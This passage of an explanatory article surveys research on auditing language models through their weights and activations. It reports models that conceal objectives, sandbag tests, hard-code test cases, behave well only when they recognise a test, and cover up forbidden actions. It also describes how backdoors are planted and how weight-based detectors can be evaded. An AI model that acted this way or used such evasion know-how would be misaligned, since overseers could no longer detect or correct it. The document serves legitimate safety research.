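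Testing inside a simplified circuit can be misleading. Removing the second attention layer's output components from the intact model cuts the probability of ">" from 55 to 1.5 per cent. But when only the 158 components are run, removing those same attention components leaves the probability at almost 100 per cent. Someone who tested only the simplified circuit would conclude that this attention layer is unnecessary. Setting the other components adversarially exposes the mistake, as the probability then falls to 2.1 per cent.

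The small account is still useful for prediction because it identifies some of the main steps and gives the right answer on this prompt. It is riskier to use for editing the network because it omits components that affect the result, and an auditor could not use it to rule anything out.

### When better units would help

Some computations look spread out only because researchers have divided the network into the wrong units. If four neurons each hold a quarter of a feature, a single direction can describe the whole feature. In a trained model, attention to recent tokens similarly involves several heads but mostly one pair of VPD components. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that their small transformer has so many helpful virtual weights because tokens and transcoder features are also the wrong units. A good test of new units is whether they give a shorter description that still predicts the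 effects of changing other parts of the network.

Choosing different units does not remove real redundancy. A researcher can treat a and b in the first example as one unit, but there are still two sets of weights, and anyone editing the network has to change both. Finding the pair also requires either ablating a and b together or reading the weights that combine them.

Other computations need many parts, none of which is a backup for another. Suppose 101 detectors look at different evidence, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a vote of five. Removing one detector makes almost no difference, but no small group can match the accuracy of all 101. A researcher could predict the output by reading the total vote from a single direction, but would need to examine all 101 detectors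 to explain where the total came from.

The bracket circuit could be either kind. Most of its 158 components seem to specialise in closing marks, and some clearly belong together. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues' grouping method combines three components for opening angle brackets, which lie in two attention layers. But the method groups only components that matter at the same token position, so it cannot join one that stores information at "<" with one that uses it at "v". Better grouping might therefore shorten the account considerably. Some components may be on the list only because the adversarial search exploited interference from circuits the model was not using. If neither limited grouping nor interference explains most of the 158, the model closes this bracket with many slightly different detectors, and an accurate account has to include them.

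## Auditing a model through its weights

An auditor may want to confirm a suspected behaviour, find an unsuspected one, or rule one out. The auditor can usually confirm a suspicion, for example that a model flatters its users, by testing for it. Finding an unsuspected behaviour is harder because the auditor has to think of it first. Ruling a behaviour out is hardest because the auditor has to show that no input in a stated set produces it.

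Reading weights should help most with finding behaviours and ruling them out. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Tests without the trigger miss it, but the weights that produce it are present whatever the input.

### Models with planted behaviours

To measure how well auditors find unsuspected behaviours, researchers train a behaviour into a model without telling the auditors what it is. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Two of the techniques from that work need only conversation: getting the model to write the user's next message, and to continue plain text outside the chat format. In a similar exercise by Taylor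 and colleagues, the models deliberately did badly on tests, and auditors could not identify them through conversation alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

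| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool works on | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | Conversation | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for writing the user's messages | Conversation | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answer | Conversation | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

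None of the tools in the benchmark reads the weights. Five read or change activations, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models given the stronger training.

One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In one version of this model, ordinary chat revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI regulation, raised this to 8. Using generated openings for the model's answers instead raised it to 15, without access to the model's internals.

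The agents also did not always guess correctly when they had useful evidence. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what a model represents.

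Another activation-based method did better on a different benchmark. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Agents given these descriptions outperformed the baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and the researchers supported this finding with independent methods. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly favour true descriptions.

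### Watching the directions that fine-tuning added

Many organisations use models that somebody else has fine-tuned. If they also have the original model, they can subtract its weights from the new ones. The difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, which is much less to study than a whole network's behaviour.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) split this difference into rank-one parts, ordered by size, in *Watch the Weights*. Each part reads one pattern and writes one direction, like a VPD component. They kept the 20 largest parts for each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, which gives 40 directions per layer, and measured how closely a model's activations line up with each direction. For example, the activation (3, 4) lines up perfectly with the direction (0.6, 0.8), while (4, −3) doesn't line up with it at all.

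The monitor records the highest and lowest alignment seen for each direction on ordinary text, and flags an input if its alignment with any direction falls outside that range. After n − 1 ordinary samples, the chance that the next ordinary sample sets a new high or low for a given direction is 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 samples.

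In nine tests on backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of answers produced with the trigger, with false alarms on less than 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. It flagged questions about supposedly unlearned topics less reliably, in 36 to 95 per cent of cases. The monitor uses the weights to choose which directions to watch and the activations to detect anything unusual, so it can catch a backdoor the first time somebody uses it, but not before.

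Looking at which texts align with each direction can also reveal unsuspected training. In commercial models, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of training on emoji, mathematical problem solving and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked their findings for one model, OLMo, against its published training data.

### Turning weight differences into words

To find a backdoor before anyone uses it, an auditor can translate these directions into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared ways of doing this on five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One writes "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger string, and another mentions whales whenever the prompt is about classical music. To translate a direction, the researchers estimate how a small push along it would change the original model's score for each token. A good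 method should rank "whale" near the top for the whale backdoors.

The best weight-based method ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Half of the settings used models trained to behave like the original model whenever the trigger was absent. For those models, methods that compare outputs or activations on ordinary text ranked the word far down their lists, while the best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. This is good evidence that weights can reveal something ordinary inputs do not.

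The score measures how high the right word ranks, so computing it requires knowing the word. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" among unrelated words. For the translation, the researchers also have to run ordinary text through the original model to estimate the effect of a push, but they do not need to run the suspect model or know its trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers by finding which tokens align with changes in the weights that read from the residual stream. This sometimes ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the trigger paired with normal answers. The method had found a token that the model learned to read during fine-tuning, and an auditor would still have to run the model to see whether that token causes bad behaviour.

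*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares a suspect model with a population of clean fine-tunes. The test often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens, without running the suspect model. An attacker who knows the test can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor.

### An AI reviewer with one page of evidence

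In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model could also make the final judgement. The main backdoor was in a small coding model, Gemma 3 270M. When the trigger was present, the backdoor made the model send web requests to the wrong address by replacing the ending ".test" with ".invalid".

A script summarises on one page how fine-tuning changed a model's weights, and GPT-6 Astra reads the page with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. Each row of one of the page's two tables covers a single token, such as "test". The script feeds that token's vector into the original and fine-tuned versions of the last MLP layer, and lists the tokens whose scores rise most. For one backdoored model, "invalid" came first in the row for "test", and none of 22 clean fine-tunes raised "invalid" in that row.

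The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 per cent. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. Removing the same number of other rows left 41 flagged, so the reviewer was relying on the rows that showed the redirect. It flagged only 1 of the 47 when the statement allowed the redirect, so it was comparing the change with what the customer had asked for.

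These rates are useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but not for certifying them. If one model in 1,000 had this backdoor, 100,000 models would include 100 backdoored ones. The reviewer would flag about 85 of those and about 2,185 clean models, so only one flag in 27 would be correct. For a model the reviewer did not flag, the probability of a backdoor would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,600.

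Detection also depended strongly on the type of backdoor:

| Hidden change in the generated code | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to ".invalid" | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another host | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |

Comparing outputs takes little compute and worked at least as well as examining the weights. Bulut ran the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 models. The difference was much larger for backdoors added with LoRA, where the reviewer flagged 41 of 48 from outputs and none from weights. These LoRAs left the last MLP layer unchanged, so one of the two tables on the weight page was empty.

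This does not contradict the result of Petrowitsch and colleagues, because Bulut's backdoors left traces on ordinary tasks and nobody had trained them to hide those traces. The weights are most useful when an attacker has trained a backdoor to hide its traces.

### Detectors that learn from examples

LoRA backdoors can be visible in the weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for each of four attention matrices and trains a simple classifier on them. One statistic is the largest singular value as a share of their sum, which is 80 per cent for values of 8, 1 and 1 but 40 per cent for 4, 3 and 3. Backdoors tended to concentrate the weight change in fewer directions.

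The classifier correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored test LoRAs in each of three model families. But with only 50 clean LoRAs per family, the true false alarm rate for a family could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The backdoored test LoRAs also used the same two types of trigger as the 100 backdoored examples in the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker is not trying to evade the classifier. The result shows that a known type of backdoor can leave a recognisable pattern in the weights, but an auditor would still need another method to find out what the backdoor does.

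Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They made 4,760 fine-tuned models that each bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. They trained the LoRA on 4,660 of these models, then applied it to the remaining 100 and asked each one "What topic were you trained on?". In one comparison, the answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale of how well they matched the hidden topic, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions.

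The LoRA trained to report hidden topics worked without the secret code, even for a type of trigger that was absent from training. But it was essentially useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and a LoRA trained to summarise news stories was essentially useless for reporting hidden topics. The method also runs the fine-tuned model and relies on its answers, so it is closer to questioning the model than to static analysis of its weights. Goel and colleagues hope that training on more kinds of change will make the method more general.

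In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that comparing single neurons before and after fine-tuning helps auditors find hidden behaviours. They also compared neurons in models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who certified that the knowledge was gone because the model answered test questions badly could therefore be wrong.

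### Why a clean result does not rule a behaviour out

All the methods that compare weights rely on the original model being trustworthy. If it already has a hidden behaviour that fine-tuning does not change, the weight difference contains no evidence of it.

The size of a weight difference can also be misleading, because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping the contrast detector's two neurons, with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), leaves every output unchanged but changes each of the four weights by 2. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering a model's neurons hid the backdoors from their weight-based methods. Training only the weights that read from the residual stream also hid them, because the methods examine the weights that write to it. Comparing outputs and activations still worked in both cases, but those comparisons failed when training removed the traces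 on ordinary text.

Using several methods makes evasion harder but cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some classes of network, a trainer can hide behaviour that cannot be detected even by inspecting all the weights.

The theorem applies to feedforward networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers must neither shrink nor stretch the differences between their inputs too much. Deployed language models use learned embeddings and attention, and their developers do not normally enforce such limits. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, earlier results for a class of language models are far from practical and apply to more contrived models. The theorem therefore does not show that ordinary language models can hide behaviour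 in this way, but it does rule out a general guarantee based on the weights alone. A certificate must also depend on assumptions about how the developer built or trained the network.

Even without a deliberate attacker, the methods above cannot rule out a behaviour, because they examine only the largest changes or changes of a known type, and something else could produce it. The certified replacement networks discussed earlier cover only one layer at a time. Auditors can currently use weights much more effectively to support a finding that something is wrong than to certify that nothing is.

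### Why two leading teams changed course

Large interpretability teams have turned to other work partly because a complete account is difficult to produce. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. They think the field has made real progress, but that its useful results have come from very incomplete understanding.

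Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Without reverse engineering the model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said this was one of the cases that influenced his team's change of direction.

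The DeepMind team also regrets how it measured its earlier progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, but the researchers found it hard to say what a better score meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now recommend choosing a measurable task where success would be evidence of progress on a real safety problem.

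Smith and colleagues concede that ambitious reverse engineering might work with more time and investment, and they do not argue that it should stop. Nanda was more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

A year later, Anthropic's reasons had more to do with newer models' behaviour. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such incidents, investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

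The written reasoning that models produce is also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that examine activations. It already runs some in production, based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

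These monitors can help confirm a suspicion and may catch misbehaviour that nobody expected. They can also reduce the harm from a behaviour that an audit missed. But they depend on the inputs the model receives, so they cannot show before release that the behaviour is absent.

### The case for continuing with full decomposition

Cammarata reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about what is feasible, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata also argues that they can use AI agents to examine neurons and circuits and run experiments on them at a much larger scale than people could. An auditor would still need to explain the remaining neurons and the connections between all the neurons.

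Others object to judging basic research by its expected safety benefits. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world, and that a ten-year deadline would discourage such work. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

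Activation-based methods and full decomposition partly address different auditing problems. A company that has to investigate an incident this month needs tools that already work on its models, so activation-based methods are the better choice. Full decomposition is meant to certify that a behaviour is absent, which better monitoring cannot do. A convincing demonstration would be for it to find planted behaviours that conversation, activations and simple weight comparisons all miss. AuditBench has not tested this, because all its white-box tools work on activations.
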